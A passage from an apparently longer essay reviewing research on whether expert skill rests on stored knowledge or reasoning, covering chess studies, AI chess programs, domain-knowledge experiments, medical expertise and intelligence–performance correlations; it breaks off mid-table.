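A correlation that high shows that players rank in nearly the same order in blitz as in slow games, but it does not measure how well they play. Suppose three players perform at 2600, 2400 and 2200 in slow games, and each plays 300 points worse in blitz. The correlation between their slow and fast performance would still be perfect. Their blitz results would not reveal the drop either, because their opponents are equally short of time. Kasparov's matches are more informative because he was under far more time pressure than his opponents.

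A computer can measure the drop directly by comparing each move with its own choice. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst did this for top grandmasters in 2003. They generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's best. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games, at about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, at under 30 seconds a move. At those rates, a player who makes 40 moves a game would blunder once every five slow games and once every three or four rapid games.

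Chabris and Hearst called the increase in blunders substantial and took it as evidence for search. Gobet replied that cutting thinking time to less than a sixth had raised blunders by only 36.5 per cent, and that the rise should have been larger if the skill were based on search. He added that the program caught only gross tactical mistakes, whereas an accumulation of small errors often decides games between top players. The figures may therefore understate how much the grandmasters' play worsened.

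Gobet's reply also rests on the doubtful assumption that a sixfold cut in time should greatly impair search. A player who considers three moves at every turn must examine about three times as many positions to see one ply further. With a sixth of the time, that player's search is less than two ply shallower.

Speed of calculation is another problem for the argument's first step. Campitelli and Gobet found that stronger players examine more positions per minute, as did Connors and colleagues, and stronger players would keep that advantage in a short game. Differences in skill could therefore persist under a time limit even if they came entirely from search. We can't tell from Burns's correlation whether a player recognises the right move at once or calculates it in three seconds.

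The second step is also less secure than a correlation of 0.9 suggests. Van Harreveld and colleagues compared games played under different time limits, both on an online server and in world championship matches. In both settings, the stronger player's advantage predicted the result less well as time got shorter. Burns also found that fast games narrow the gap between stronger and weaker players, but in his data the effect shrank as skill rose, which fits the idea that strong players depend less on slow thought. Van Harreveld and colleagues concluded instead that slow thought matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Faster games may also contain more random slips, which would make results less predictable whatever skill consists of.

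The speed evidence shows that much of a strong player's advantage is available within seconds. Some of that advantage surely comes from recognition, given how quickly masters take in a position in the memory experiments, but the results of fast games can't show how much.

### What players gain by thinking longer

Comparing a player's first idea with the same player's final choice avoids the problem of rankings. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) made this comparison in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, giving players five minutes for each tactical problem. The stronger players had better first ideas, as recognition theories predict. But on complex positions, players at both skill levels tended to improve on their first idea by thinking longer, which would have helped the experts little if they relied on recognition alone.

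This is evidence against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who used chess to argue that experts act intuitively and rarely deliberate. *Concepts without intuition lose the game* argues that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search. It rejects Dreyfus's view as too extreme, along with the opposite view that a master's intuitions are really rational judgements.

How much players gain from more thinking time depends on the type of position. In an experiment that mixed tactical problems with questions of long-term strategy, players just below master level chose better moves when they had more time, but masters did not. Perhaps the masters' quick choices left little room for improvement. Strategic positions may also lack a short sequence of moves that proves one plan better than another.

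Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* reports an analysis of professional tournaments in which quicker moves were better on average, even between positions of equal objective difficulty, which might seem to suggest that thinking longer does harm. Silicon Canals adds that the researchers left out each player's first 15 moves, which may come from memory, and counted a move as good only if it matched the first choice of Stockfish 17, a leading chess program. The pattern held in slow, rapid and blitz games.

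But players decide how long to think, and they presumably think longest when nothing on the board looks familiar. A position that is easy by a computer's standard can still be hard for a player who has never studied that kind of structure. The slow moves may therefore be worse because the position was unfamiliar, and they might have been worse still without the extra thought. Moxley and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing earlier and later choices by the same person in the same position.

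### Chess programs that turn search into knowledge

It is hard to vary knowledge and search independently in people, but programmers can do it in chess programs because they control how many positions a program examines and the knowledge it uses to judge them. Traditional programs searched enormous numbers of positions and judged each with fairly crude rules. More recent ones learn to judge positions well enough to search far fewer. The same ability can therefore come from search in one system and stored knowledge in another.

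AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games. It combined a neural network, which suggested moves and estimated who was winning, with a search that tried out the suggested moves. At first the network's suggestions were random, but looking ahead leads to better moves even when the network is poor. The program therefore played games against itself using search, then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next round of search better, and the cycle repeated. In this way AlphaZero stored the results of calculation as knowledge, so it no longer had to work them out each time.

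AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours and played 44 million games. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. The trained program beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest traditional programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator. The rules of chess specify exactly which position follows from each move and when a game is won, so the program could try any move almost instantly and always get the correct result. Chemists and doctors have nothing comparable, since they usually have to try something in the real world and wait for the result. AlphaZero therefore shows that a system can rebuild an expert's knowledge from first principles when it can test possibilities quickly and exactly, but it doesn't show how well this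 would work in fields where such testing isn't possible.

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and left out search during play. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on positions from 10 million human games that Stockfish had evaluated. The network estimated the value of each legal move and played the one with the highest estimate, without working through any replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, whose ratings are not directly comparable with official ones.

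This result shows that a system can store a great deal of chess skill in advance, but not that human masters do the same. It appears to support Chase and Simon strongly, because the network plays at a high level by something like recognition. However, the network learned from evaluations that Stockfish had calculated, so its knowledge came from search even though it did no search during the game. Its many layers of computation might also do something similar to looking ahead, without listing moves and replies as a traditional program does.

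If such a network depends on stored patterns, it should have trouble when they no longer apply. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026) tested this with a transformer of the same size, 270 million parameters, trained to imitate the moves in human games. The researchers gave it unusual positions and chess variants that were absent from its training data.

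The network almost always made legal moves, even in these unfamiliar settings. It also found good moves in many specially chosen puzzles and adapted its strategy to a limited extent in full games. But it chose strategies less reliably than it followed the rules, especially in very unusual positions, and it did worse than programs that search. The gap was smaller in games against people on Lichess. During training, the network learned how the pieces move before it learned to choose good moves.

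The network played legally on boards it had never seen, which it could not have done by only memorising whole positions, so some of what it stored was general. Its judgement of which legal move is best carried over less well. A program that searches can partly make up for poor judgement in a strange position by trying moves out, but a network without search has to rely on what it learned from ordinary games. This may also explain why human players gain most from extra thought on complex positions.

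### How far masters' calculation depends on their knowledge

Chess masters therefore do calculate, and in difficult positions they calculate extensively. This counts against the first premise of the removal argument if "mostly stored knowledge" means that experts seldom have to work anything out. But their calculation depends heavily on knowledge of chess. In SEARCH, Gobet's computer model of how players look ahead, a simulated player near grandmaster level got 62 per cent of the moves it considered from templates, 23 per cent from chunks and 15 per cent from general rules of thumb. These percentages follow from the theory built into the model, so they aren't independent evidence for it, but they illustrate how search can rely mainly on stored patterns.

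People also cannot replace that knowledge with brute calculation. Few of the Swiss players examined more than eight positions a minute, and even ten times that rate is negligible compared with the millions a second that Stockfish examined. A person who lost all knowledge of chess beyond the rules would calculate at a beginner's level, with no good way to decide which moves to examine or when to stop. So for human players, removing the knowledge would remove most of the skill, even though using the skill involves a lot of reasoning.

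Calculating well at chess doesn't necessarily indicate high fluid intelligence. Masters spend years practising calculation, and part of what they gain may be procedural knowledge, such as the habit of checking an opponent's forcing replies first. If so, some of the skill that Holding credited to search is also learned. The experiments on search depth can't separate this learned skill from a general talent for reasoning, because they measure how players think, not how they acquired the ability.

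## What domain knowledge does in other fields

Learned skill and a talent for reasoning are hard to tell apart in chess masters because able people tend to learn more. So researchers have looked for people who have one without the other, such as children who know a game better than adults, or adults with modest IQ scores who are very good at one difficult task.

### Knowledge in place of ability

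In 1978 the psychologist Michelene Chi compared ten-year-olds who played in chess tournaments with adults who had played as children but had since stopped. In *Memory development*, Chi (1990) reports that the children recalled 9.3 pieces from a chess position and the adults 5.9. With lists of digits, however, the children recalled 6.1 and the adults 7.8, so the children did not have better memories in general. Chi added that the adults' lead on digits may not mean they have a larger short-term memory either, since an adult can remember 9 and 6 as one chunk, 96.

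Chi's study was small and included no novice children or expert adults. *Domain-specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, a 1990 conference paper by Wolfgang Schneider, describes a larger version that added both groups, with 20 people in each of the four. The children were about 12 and the adults about 26. Each person briefly saw a real chess position, a random one, and a control board on which plain wooden pieces stood among triangles, circles and rectangles. The table gives the average number of items they recalled immediately afterwards.

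| Group | Real position | Random position | Control board | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child experts | 8.8 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Adult experts | 7.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| Child novices | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Adult novices | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

Expertise made a reliable difference on real positions and age did not. On digits, age made a difference and expertise did not.

But age is only a rough stand-in for ability. Schneider, Korkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, an earlier paper with the same main title, measured ability directly. They gave 576 German children in grades 3, 5 and 7 a 13-question quiz on football and counted those with eight or more correct answers as experts. They also used a verbal ability test to divide each grade into high and low aptitude. The children then listened twice to a story about a young player's big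 match, reading along if they wished, and answered ten questions about it. On average, low-aptitude experts remembered more details and drew more correct inferences than high-aptitude novices, and did about as well as high-aptitude experts.

In a second experiment, 185 children retold the story in their own words, and the researchers counted how many of its 36 ideas they included. Among seventh graders, the low-aptitude experts recalled 19.8 ideas and the high-aptitude experts 19.0, while the two novice groups recalled 13.5 and 13.1. Third-grade experts recalled slightly more than 13.5, at least as many as novices four years older. When the researchers analysed the children's full scores rather than groups, knowledge usually explained more than 25 per cent of the variation in results, and aptitude typically explained 1 to 3 per cent.

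The aptitude test covered vocabulary, sentence completion and word classification, so it measured crystallized ability at least as much as fluid ability. The experiments therefore show that knowledge of football mattered more than general verbal ability, but they provide little evidence about fluid reasoning. The story was also easy, and Schneider and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They cite a study in which fifth graders read a harder passage about robots, a subject none of them knew well. The abler children in that study were clearly better at drawing inferences.

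Even in the football story, aptitude mattered for spotting contradictions. The story contained three deliberate ones, such as calling the hero a fast player and later describing him as slow and sluggish. By seventh grade, high-aptitude children found more of them. Among the football experts, high-aptitude children found an average of 1.5 and low-aptitude children found 1.1. Noticing that a fast player has become slow requires attention to the text but no special knowledge of football.

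The best-known study of adults took place at a racetrack. Handicappers estimate horses' chances from their past races, which can require considering many factors together. For example, a slow time counts less against a horse that had to run wide round the bends. In *A Day at the Races*, Ceci and Liker claimed that regular racegoers do this with extremely complex reasoning, even when their IQ scores are low. They identified experts by how well the racegoers predicted which horses would be favourites when the betting closed. They found almost no correlation between the experts' IQ scores and the complexity of their reasoning.

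*Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reports an average IQ of 100.8 for the 14 experts and 99.3 for the 16 non-experts. The non-experts were also experienced racegoers, so years at the track could not explain the difference in skill, and average IQ did not seem to explain it either. But with groups this small, the figures are compatible with a true difference of about ten IQ points in either direction.

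In 1988 Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry re-analysed the data and found a link with IQ after all. The correlation between IQ and how often people identified the top horse was 0.35 among the experts and −0.25 among the non-experts. Measurement error tends to weaken correlations, and correcting for it raised the experts' figure to 0.59. Ceci and Liker replied the same year in a paper subtitled "When the Critics Go Fishing". Fishing is a common accusation in statistics, meaning that someone searched the data until a convenient result turned up.

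The sample of 30 people was too small to settle the dispute. By the usual calculation, a correlation of 0.35 among 14 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The results do support a more modest claim, that some people with below-average IQs handled a complicated task well after years of practice. Their skill also seems to have been specific to horses. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn write in *A day at the stock market* that knowledge of this kind does not transfer to an unfamiliar situation until someone points out the similarity. That would be surprising if the racegoers had a high general reasoning ability that IQ tests had missed.

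### Whether knowledge and ability add or interact

Someone with a great deal of knowledge might still benefit from being quicker or having a better memory. Researchers usually test this with an equation:

performance = a + b × knowledge + c × ability + d × knowledge × ability

One extra point of ability raises performance by c + d × knowledge. If d is zero, the effects of knowledge and ability add together, and ability helps an expert as much as a novice. If d is negative, ability matters less as knowledge grows, and at some level of knowledge it may stop mattering.

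The results for the football story suggest that ability barely matters at any level of knowledge, but knowledge and ability had clearly additive effects in a different task with football material. In *Expertise, Aptitude, and Strategic Remembering*, Schneider and Bjorklund (1992) gave 225 second and fourth graders pictures of 20 football terms, such as "penalty kick" and "goal net". The children had two minutes to arrange the pictures and two more to study them, and then wrote down all they could remember. The table shows the percentages recalled by fourth graders.

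| | High IQ | Low IQ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football experts | 76 | 63 | 13 |
| Football novices | 62 | 51 | 11 |
| Difference | 14 | 12 | |

The low-IQ experts did as well as the high-IQ novices, so knowledge made up for a lower IQ in that sense. But IQ had about as large an effect among experts as among novices. The children's interest in football did not explain the differences in memory.

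The different result may be due to the task. Sorting the pictures into groups such as players and equipment can help a child remember a list, but the child has to think of using this strategy. A story about a match already has an order that a football fan can follow. The experts in this study also knew less, since a child needed only five correct answers out of ten to count as an expert.

Much of the research on adults concerns working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while doing something with it. In a typical test, people solve sums while remembering a list of words. Working memory is closely related to fluid intelligence, and a small capacity limits how much a person can reason about at once. Some psychologists have suggested that experts get round this limit by using long-term memory instead, which Hambrick and colleagues call the circumvention-of-limits hypothesis.

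An experiment by William Chase and Anders Ericsson shows how this could work. They trained two young adults with ordinary memories to repeat lists of digits. After more than 260 sessions, one could repeat 82 digits and the other 68, while most people manage about seven. Both mainly coded the digits as running times. One of them, a keen runner, might remember 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He then stored the times in an order he had prepared. He could still repeat only about six letters, so his short-term memory had not grown.

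Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended this idea to experts in general in 1995. As Gobet summarises their theory, experts store new information in long-term memory quickly by attaching it to patterns and schemas they already have, and by using retrieval structures, sets of cues learned in advance. The runner's prepared order of times is a retrieval structure. Warne (2025), in *Crystallized Intelligence*, makes a similar point about ordinary learning: people can handle far more information than working memory alone would allow because they can draw on long-term memory while solving a problem.

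Working memory can still matter to an expert. In 2002 David Hambrick and Randall Engle studied 181 adults who differed widely in age, working memory and knowledge of baseball. The adults listened to simulated radio commentaries on baseball games and then answered questions about what had happened. Knowledge of baseball had by far the largest effect, but a larger working memory also helped, and it helped people who knew a lot about baseball at least as much as it helped those who knew little.

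Two later studies of other skills had similar results. Hambrick and colleagues report that among 155 students with varying experience of poker, knowledge of the game explained 35.8 per cent of the variation in skills such as judging a hand, and working memory explained a further 7.1 per cent. Among pianists sight-reading unfamiliar music, hours of deliberate practice explained 45 per cent of the variation in performance, and working memory another 7.4 per cent. The benefit of working memory did not shrink as knowledge or practice increased in either study.

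A study of geological mapping gave a different result. Hambrick, Julie Libarkin and colleagues (2012) took 67 people, from beginners to experienced geologists, to the Tobacco Root Mountains in Montana. They had to work out the structure of the bedrock from where it came to the surface and draw a map, which requires imagining layers of rock in three dimensions. People with better visuospatial ability drew better maps if they had little geological knowledge, but the ability made no detectable difference among those with a great deal of knowledge.

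The tasks may have made different demands. A baseball commentary is full of events that no one could have predicted, so even a lifelong fan has to take them in as they come. An experienced geologist may recognise a fold from a few outcrops and no longer need to picture every layer. The two studies also measured different abilities. But these explanations came after the results, and 67 people may have been too few to estimate an interaction reliably, since that requires a large sample.

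The evidence so far suggests that knowledge usually adds to ability and only sometimes replaces it. Knowledge also tends to have the larger influence. In the poker study, it explained five times as much of the variation as working memory did. Such ratios depend on who takes part. A sample that ranges from novices to regular players will make knowledge look important, and a sample of university students will make ability look less important than it is, because students tend to be similar in ability.

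### How knowledge changes the reasoning itself

Research on physics problems suggests that knowledge changes how people reason, whereas an equation with separate terms for knowledge and ability treats reasoning as the same process whatever a person knows. In 1981 Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects involved, such as springs or blocks on slopes, while the doctoral students grouped them by the physical principle that would solve them, such as conservation of energy.

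Suppose a block slides from rest down a smooth slope of height h. How fast is it moving at the bottom? A student who sees a slope problem may begin with the forces. If the slope makes an angle θ with the ground and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the block accelerates at g sin θ over a distance of h / sin θ. Its speed v at the bottom is then given by

v² = 2 × (g sin θ) × (h / sin θ) = 2gh

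A physicist who recognizes an energy problem doesn't calculate the forces. The block has mass m, so it loses mgh of potential energy and gains ½mv² of energy of motion. Setting these equal gives v² = 2gh in one step, and the physicist can see from the start that the angle doesn't matter. A slope 1.25 metres high gives a speed of about 5 metres per second. The same step gives the speed of a pendulum that has swung down 1.25 metres, although it looks nothing like a block on a slope.

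Psychologists call what the physicist has learned a problem schema, which is stored knowledge of how to recognise and solve a type of problem. The schema determines which facts the physicist pays attention to and where the reasoning begins. Like a chess template, it connects a familiar type of situation to a way of dealing with it. But a template starts from particular pieces on particular squares, whereas the physicist's schema applies to problems that can look very different from one another.

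The sorting experiment had only 16 participants, and doctoral students in physics probably reason better than the average undergraduate as well as knowing more. But the undergraduates had recently studied the principles involved, so their grouping by objects suggests they had not yet learned which features of a problem indicate which principle. Students cannot learn this from a definition of conservation of energy.

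If schemas belong to particular types of problem, an expert should be good at some problems in a field and mediocre at others. Medicine provides evidence of this. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka had doctors examine actors playing patients to find out how the best diagnosticians think. Nearly all the doctors formed a few hypotheses within minutes and then looked for information to test them. Doctors whom their colleagues considered outstanding used much the same method as the others, and a doctor's success on one case was a poor predictor of success on another.

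Doctors who diagnose one case well often do poorly on another, which researchers call case specificity. This is hard to explain if diagnosis depends mainly on a general skill, since a doctor would bring that skill to every patient. It makes sense if diagnosis requires knowledge of the particular disease. A doctor who has seen many thyroid disorders may recognise a new case quickly and still miss a rare infection.

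But a single case is also a very short test, and chance affects the result of a short test a great deal. If scores on any two cases correlate at r, a standard formula gives the correlation to expect between averages over two different sets of k cases:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.2 and ten cases in each set, the result is 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. So some doctors can be consistently better than others over many patients, even though performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on another. Their advantage might come from wider knowledge or better reasoning, and we can't tell which from case specificity.

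Doctors also learn a great deal of science before they see patients. In 1992, Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt investigated what happens to this knowledge by having medical students and practising doctors think aloud about a patient with pancreatitis. While working towards a diagnosis, the doctors mentioned the underlying biology less than advanced students did. When asked to explain the disease afterwards, however, the doctors showed a deeper understanding of the biology than the students, which suggests that they had not forgotten it.

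Boshuizen and Schmidt concluded that doctors fold their scientific knowledge into clinical concepts, and called this process encapsulation. For example, when a patient who injects drugs has a fever and chills, a student might reason that a dirty needle carried bacteria into the blood, that the immune system responded by releasing substances, and that these raised the body's temperature. An experienced doctor thinks "sepsis" and moves on to treatment. The word stands for the whole chain of reasoning, which the doctor can still work through if something about the patient doesn't fit.

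Other researchers, notably Vimla Patel and her colleagues, hold that science and clinical knowledge remain largely separate, and that doctors diagnose by associating symptoms with diseases. The doctors' good explanations suggest that they hadn't lost the science, but don't prove that they used it during the diagnosis, since a doctor could diagnose by association and remember the biology only when asked. On Patel's view, a doctor who never learned the biology should handle ordinary cases normally. If Boshuizen and Schmidt are right, this doctor's clinical concepts would lack much of their content, and the weakness should appear at least in unusual cases.

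Encapsulation may also explain a difference between medicine and chess. Stronger chess players remember more of a position, but Schmidt and Boshuizen found that medical students partway through their training often remember more details of a patient's case than experienced doctors do. A doctor who replaces the details with a few clinical concepts has less to report afterwards. Good memory for the material is therefore not a reliable sign of expertise in every field.

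### Forms of expert knowledge

The studies so far use "knowledge" to mean things as different as the rules of football and the ability to see that a slope problem is about energy. Warne distinguishes factual knowledge, such as the capital of Venezuela, from the wider category of declarative knowledge, which is anything a person can put into words, including a recipe. Experts also know things they can't easily put into words. The table divides expert knowledge into five forms, with examples from medicine.

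| Form | Example | How someone without it could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated fact | Which nerve runs through the wrist's carpal tunnel | Look it up |
| Empirical result | The dose at which a drug starts to damage the liver | Look it up, or run the tests |
| Problem schema | What appendicitis typically looks like, and how it differs from similar conditions | Study it, then see many cases |
| Procedure | How to resuscitate someone whose heart has stopped | Follow instructions and practise |
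| Tacit skill | How hard to press when putting a needle into a vein | Practise, ideally beside someone who can already do it |

An empirical result can be stated in a single sentence, but if no one has a record of it, someone has to measure it again. Problem schemas are easier to reconstruct in some fields than in others. A capable physicist who forgot the energy method could derive it again from the laws of motion, but a doctor can't derive what appendicitis looks like from first principles.

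Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge with the remark that we can know more than we can tell. Some knowledge is tacit because words convey it poorly. A person can read a full account of how to ride a bicycle and still be unable to ride one. Other tacit knowledge could be written down, but no one has done so, perhaps because it seems too obvious or the people who have it don't realise that it matters.

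The sociologist Harry Collins found both problems when he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s. No laboratory succeeded by following published papers alone. Those that got the laser to work had been in contact with people who already had a working one. The scientists did not always know which details were important, so they could not have included every important detail in a paper even if they had wanted to.

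Some unwritten knowledge can later be written down, however. Once someone discovers that a particular wire has to be short, anyone can pass that fact on. Researchers have turned some tacit knowledge into checklists and training videos. The knowledge that remains tacit is mostly skill in perception and movement, along with judgements about what matters in a particular case.

Tests of expert knowledge mostly sample facts because facts are easy to score. The football quiz covered only rules and important events, yet scores on it predicted how well children could retell a story. Knowing those facts probably does not fully explain the result. Children who know the rules have usually also watched and played a lot of football, so they know how a match tends to unfold. A novice who learned the 13 answers the evening before would score as an expert on the quiz but would probably not remember the story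 as well as an expert would.

### A hard case for the two kinds of intelligence

Some abilities are hard to classify as either fluid or crystallized intelligence. Suppose a gardener wants to know whether seedlings grow faster under red light. She puts one tray under a red lamp by the window and another under a white lamp in a cupboard, and the seedlings under the red lamp grow taller. She has learned little, because the trays also differed in daylight and temperature. A controlled experiment would keep everything the same except the colour of the lamp. If she had several trays, she would also assign them to the lamps at random, so that differences she hadn't thought of would be unlikely to favour one colour.

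People mostly learn this method, although the gardener seems to be using fluid reasoning. She may never have faced the problem before, and she has to see that daylight is a rival explanation. In 1999 Zhe Chen and David Klahr studied 87 children aged about seven to ten who were testing things such as what makes a ball roll further down a ramp. Many changed several things at once. Explicit teaching helped them make fair comparisons, and they could then use the method with different materials. Seven months later, the oldest of the taught children still did better than untaught classmates on new problems.

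Scientists, many of them extremely intelligent, made controlled comparisons for centuries before Ronald Fisher developed the case for random assignment in the 1920s. Undergraduates now learn the idea in an afternoon. By Cattell's definitions, then, experimental design is largely crystallized, because it is a learned habit that a person can apply without fresh insight.

Knowing how to design an experiment is a general skill rather than domain knowledge, since the same method works for seedlings, drugs and ramps. Warne lists research skills among those that cut across subjects, along with logical reasoning and persuasive writing, but adds that people have to master specific facts to develop them fully. A gardener comparing seedlings also needs to know that warmth affects growth, or she may not think to keep the temperature constant. Someone testing a painkiller needs to know that patients often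 feel better after taking a pill with no drug in it. An expert in experimental design who knew nothing about plants or patients could guard against some of these errors by using random assignment, but would not necessarily think to give the comparison group a dummy pill.

Designing a single experiment draws on knowledge of the field, reasoning about the specific case, and a general method that would remain if that knowledge were lost.

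## How well general ability predicts expert performance

Most expert work draws on both knowledge and reasoning, so psychologists have tested large numbers of people to find out how much each contributes. If expertise depended mainly on reasoning, people who score high on tests of fluid intelligence should tend to be the best chess players, surgeons or engineers. They do, but the correlation is usually modest, and researchers disagree about how much the choice of people to study has weakened it.

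### Intelligence and chess skill

*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants, from young beginners to players rated above 2600. Chess skill correlated 0.24 with fluid reasoning, 0.22 with crystallized knowledge, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with mental speed. Each ability therefore accounts for only 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in skill.

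Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) published a correction under the same title because they had misapplied a formula for studies that tested the same players in several ways. The average of the four correlations fell from 0.24 to 0.22, and the result for fluid reasoning did not change, but the correlations with crystallized knowledge and speed were no longer statistically significant.

That result is compatible with chess masters owing their skill to what they have learned, because the crystallized tests covered vocabulary, comprehension and general information, not chess. Knowledge of chess itself is far more strongly linked to skill. Hambrick and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which it correlated 0.68 with players' ratings, accounting for 46 per cent of the variation.

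The psychologist Phillip Ackerman has called this kind of specialised knowledge the "dark matter" of adult intelligence, because standard tests don't measure it. A test that is fair to adults in many different jobs has to leave out most of what each of them knows best. In a study published in 2000, Ackerman tested 228 educated adults aged 21 to 62 on 18 fields, including physics and law. The middle-aged adults generally knew more than the younger ones, although fluid ability declines over the same years. How much people knew about a field also depended partly on their interests, as investment theory predicts.

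Fluid reasoning correlated 0.32 with chess skill among players without an official rating, but only 0.14 among ranked players. Hambrick and colleagues give the corrected values as 0.33 and 0.10. Elo ratings have a standard deviation of about 200 points, so with a correlation of 0.10, a ranked player who is one standard deviation better at fluid reasoning is rated about 20 points higher on average. That player can expect to score 53 per cent of the points against an otherwise similar opponent.

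The correlation between reasoning and chess skill could be weaker among ranked players because of their age or the way their skill was measured, so it does not show that reasoning stops mattering once people have learned chess. The ranked players were mostly adults and the unranked ones mostly children. Researchers used ratings to measure the skill of ranked players and, in nearly every study, a set of chess problems for unranked ones. Solving an unfamiliar problem on paper may require more reasoning than playing an opening one has studied for years.

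The board game Go allows a better comparison, because Hiromi Masunaga and John Horn gave players at every level the same tests. According to Hambrick and colleagues, fluid reasoning correlated with the ability to choose good moves at 0.21 among beginners, 0.33 among intermediate players, 0.27 among experts and 0.18 among professionals. These figures do not differ reliably, and there were only 20 professionals. Tests of reasoning and memory that used Go material had a higher average correlation, 0.46.

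Yet fluid reasoning had almost no correlation with the players' official ranks, even though rank correlated strongly with scores on the move-choice test (0.71). Hambrick and colleagues suggest this is because the test presented unfamiliar positions, whereas skilled players can steer real games towards familiar ones. If that is right, experts need less reasoning in ordinary play partly because they can avoid situations that require it, which a doctor treating a patient with an unusual disease can't do.

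In the chess studies, the correlation with skill also depended on the type of ability tested. It was highest for numerical tests (0.35), followed by verbal tests (0.19) and visual and spatial tests (0.13). Among adults, the spatial correlation was only 0.03. Such a weak correlation would make sense if masters see the board through patterns they have already learned, though it is surprising for a game that involves picturing pieces on a board.

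### Why select groups give weak correlations

Height helps a lot in basketball, but among professional players it doesn't predict well who scores most, because nearly all of them are tall. A short player who reached that level must be exceptionally good at something else. Statisticians call this range restriction. A correlation is usually lower in a group with a narrow range of scores than in the wider population.

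An extreme example comes from a 2007 study of young chess players by Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet. In their elite group, the correlation between IQ and chess skill was −0.51, so the children with higher IQs tended to be the weaker players. This result is the main reason full IQ scores seemed unrelated to chess skill in the 2016 meta-analysis. Without it, Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24, similar to the correlations for separate abilities. The brighter children in the elite group had practised less. A child needs some combination of ability and practice to get into such a group, so a less able child gets in only by practising more. Within the group, ability can therefore look useless or even harmful, although it helped every child.

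If researchers know how much narrower the range has become, they can estimate what the correlation would have been without the selection. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the usual formula:

R = (r × S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² × S²/s²)

Here r is the correlation in the selected group and R is the estimate for the unselected one. The standard deviation of the scores is s in the selected group and S in the unselected one. Take the corrected correlation of 0.10 for ranked chess players, and assume for illustration that scores in a wider group would be spread 1.5 times as widely. Then

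R = 0.15 / √(0.99 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.15

The true ratio was probably smaller. Burgoyne and colleagues report that ratings in the ranked samples had an average standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 for the Elo system as a whole. Correcting for that ratio, 1.35, raises the correlation only to 0.13. The ratio would have to be about 3.5 to raise the correlation to the 0.33 found among unranked players. Range restriction therefore probably explains only a small part of the difference.

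Researchers want to find out whether ability matters less among stronger players, but the formula can't answer this because it assumes that the relationship is equally steep in the selected and unselected groups. Measurement error may weaken the correlations a little further, but Burgoyne and colleagues expect this effect to be small because chess ratings and IQ scores are both quite reliable.

### Ability and performance at work

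Research on employees uses much larger samples, and the size of the correction matters far more. For years the standard estimate of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. General cognitive ability is roughly what an IQ test measures, so it combines fluid and crystallized intelligence. The estimate was based on Hunter's earlier analysis of several hundred studies by the US Employment Service, which had tested workers and asked their supervisors to rate them.

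Hunter started from a correlation of only 0.28. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, so he corrected for the unreliability of their ratings by dividing by the square root of 0.60, which gave 0.36. He then corrected for range restriction, estimating that scores would be 1.5 times as widely spread among applicants as among the workers, and this raised the figure to 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that the second correction was far too large. The employers in Hunter's data did not use the test to choose their workers. They may have used interviews or references, which narrow the range of test scores only to the extent that they favour the people who score well on the test. If a firm hires the top half of its applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores among those hired is 60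 per cent of the spread among all applicants. If it instead hires 30 per cent of applicants by a method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the figure is 90 per cent. For the spread among applicants to be 1.5 times the spread among those hired, the hiring method would have to correlate at least 0.8 with the test, and hiring would have to be very selective.

Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the correction for range restriction. They combined the Employment Service data with two European meta-analyses and estimated the correlation at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) examined studies from this century, with 40,740 people in 153 samples. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 afterwards.

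Some researchers dispute the lower figures. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the reasons for leaving range restriction uncorrected in studies of current employees. How much correction is needed depends largely on how closely an employer's overall judgement of applicants tracks their ability, and few studies record how the employer made that judgement. Other critics object that Sackett and colleagues combined jobs of all kinds, although ability may matter more in complex work, which most experts do. But even the old estimate of 0.51 would leave about three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained by ability, and the newest estimate would leave 95 per cent unexplained.

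Hambrick and colleagues examined whether ability matters less as people gain experience. They analysed data on 10,088 members of the US armed forces in 31 jobs who had taken an aptitude test and then a hands-on test of their work.

| Time in the job | People | Correlation between aptitude and performance |
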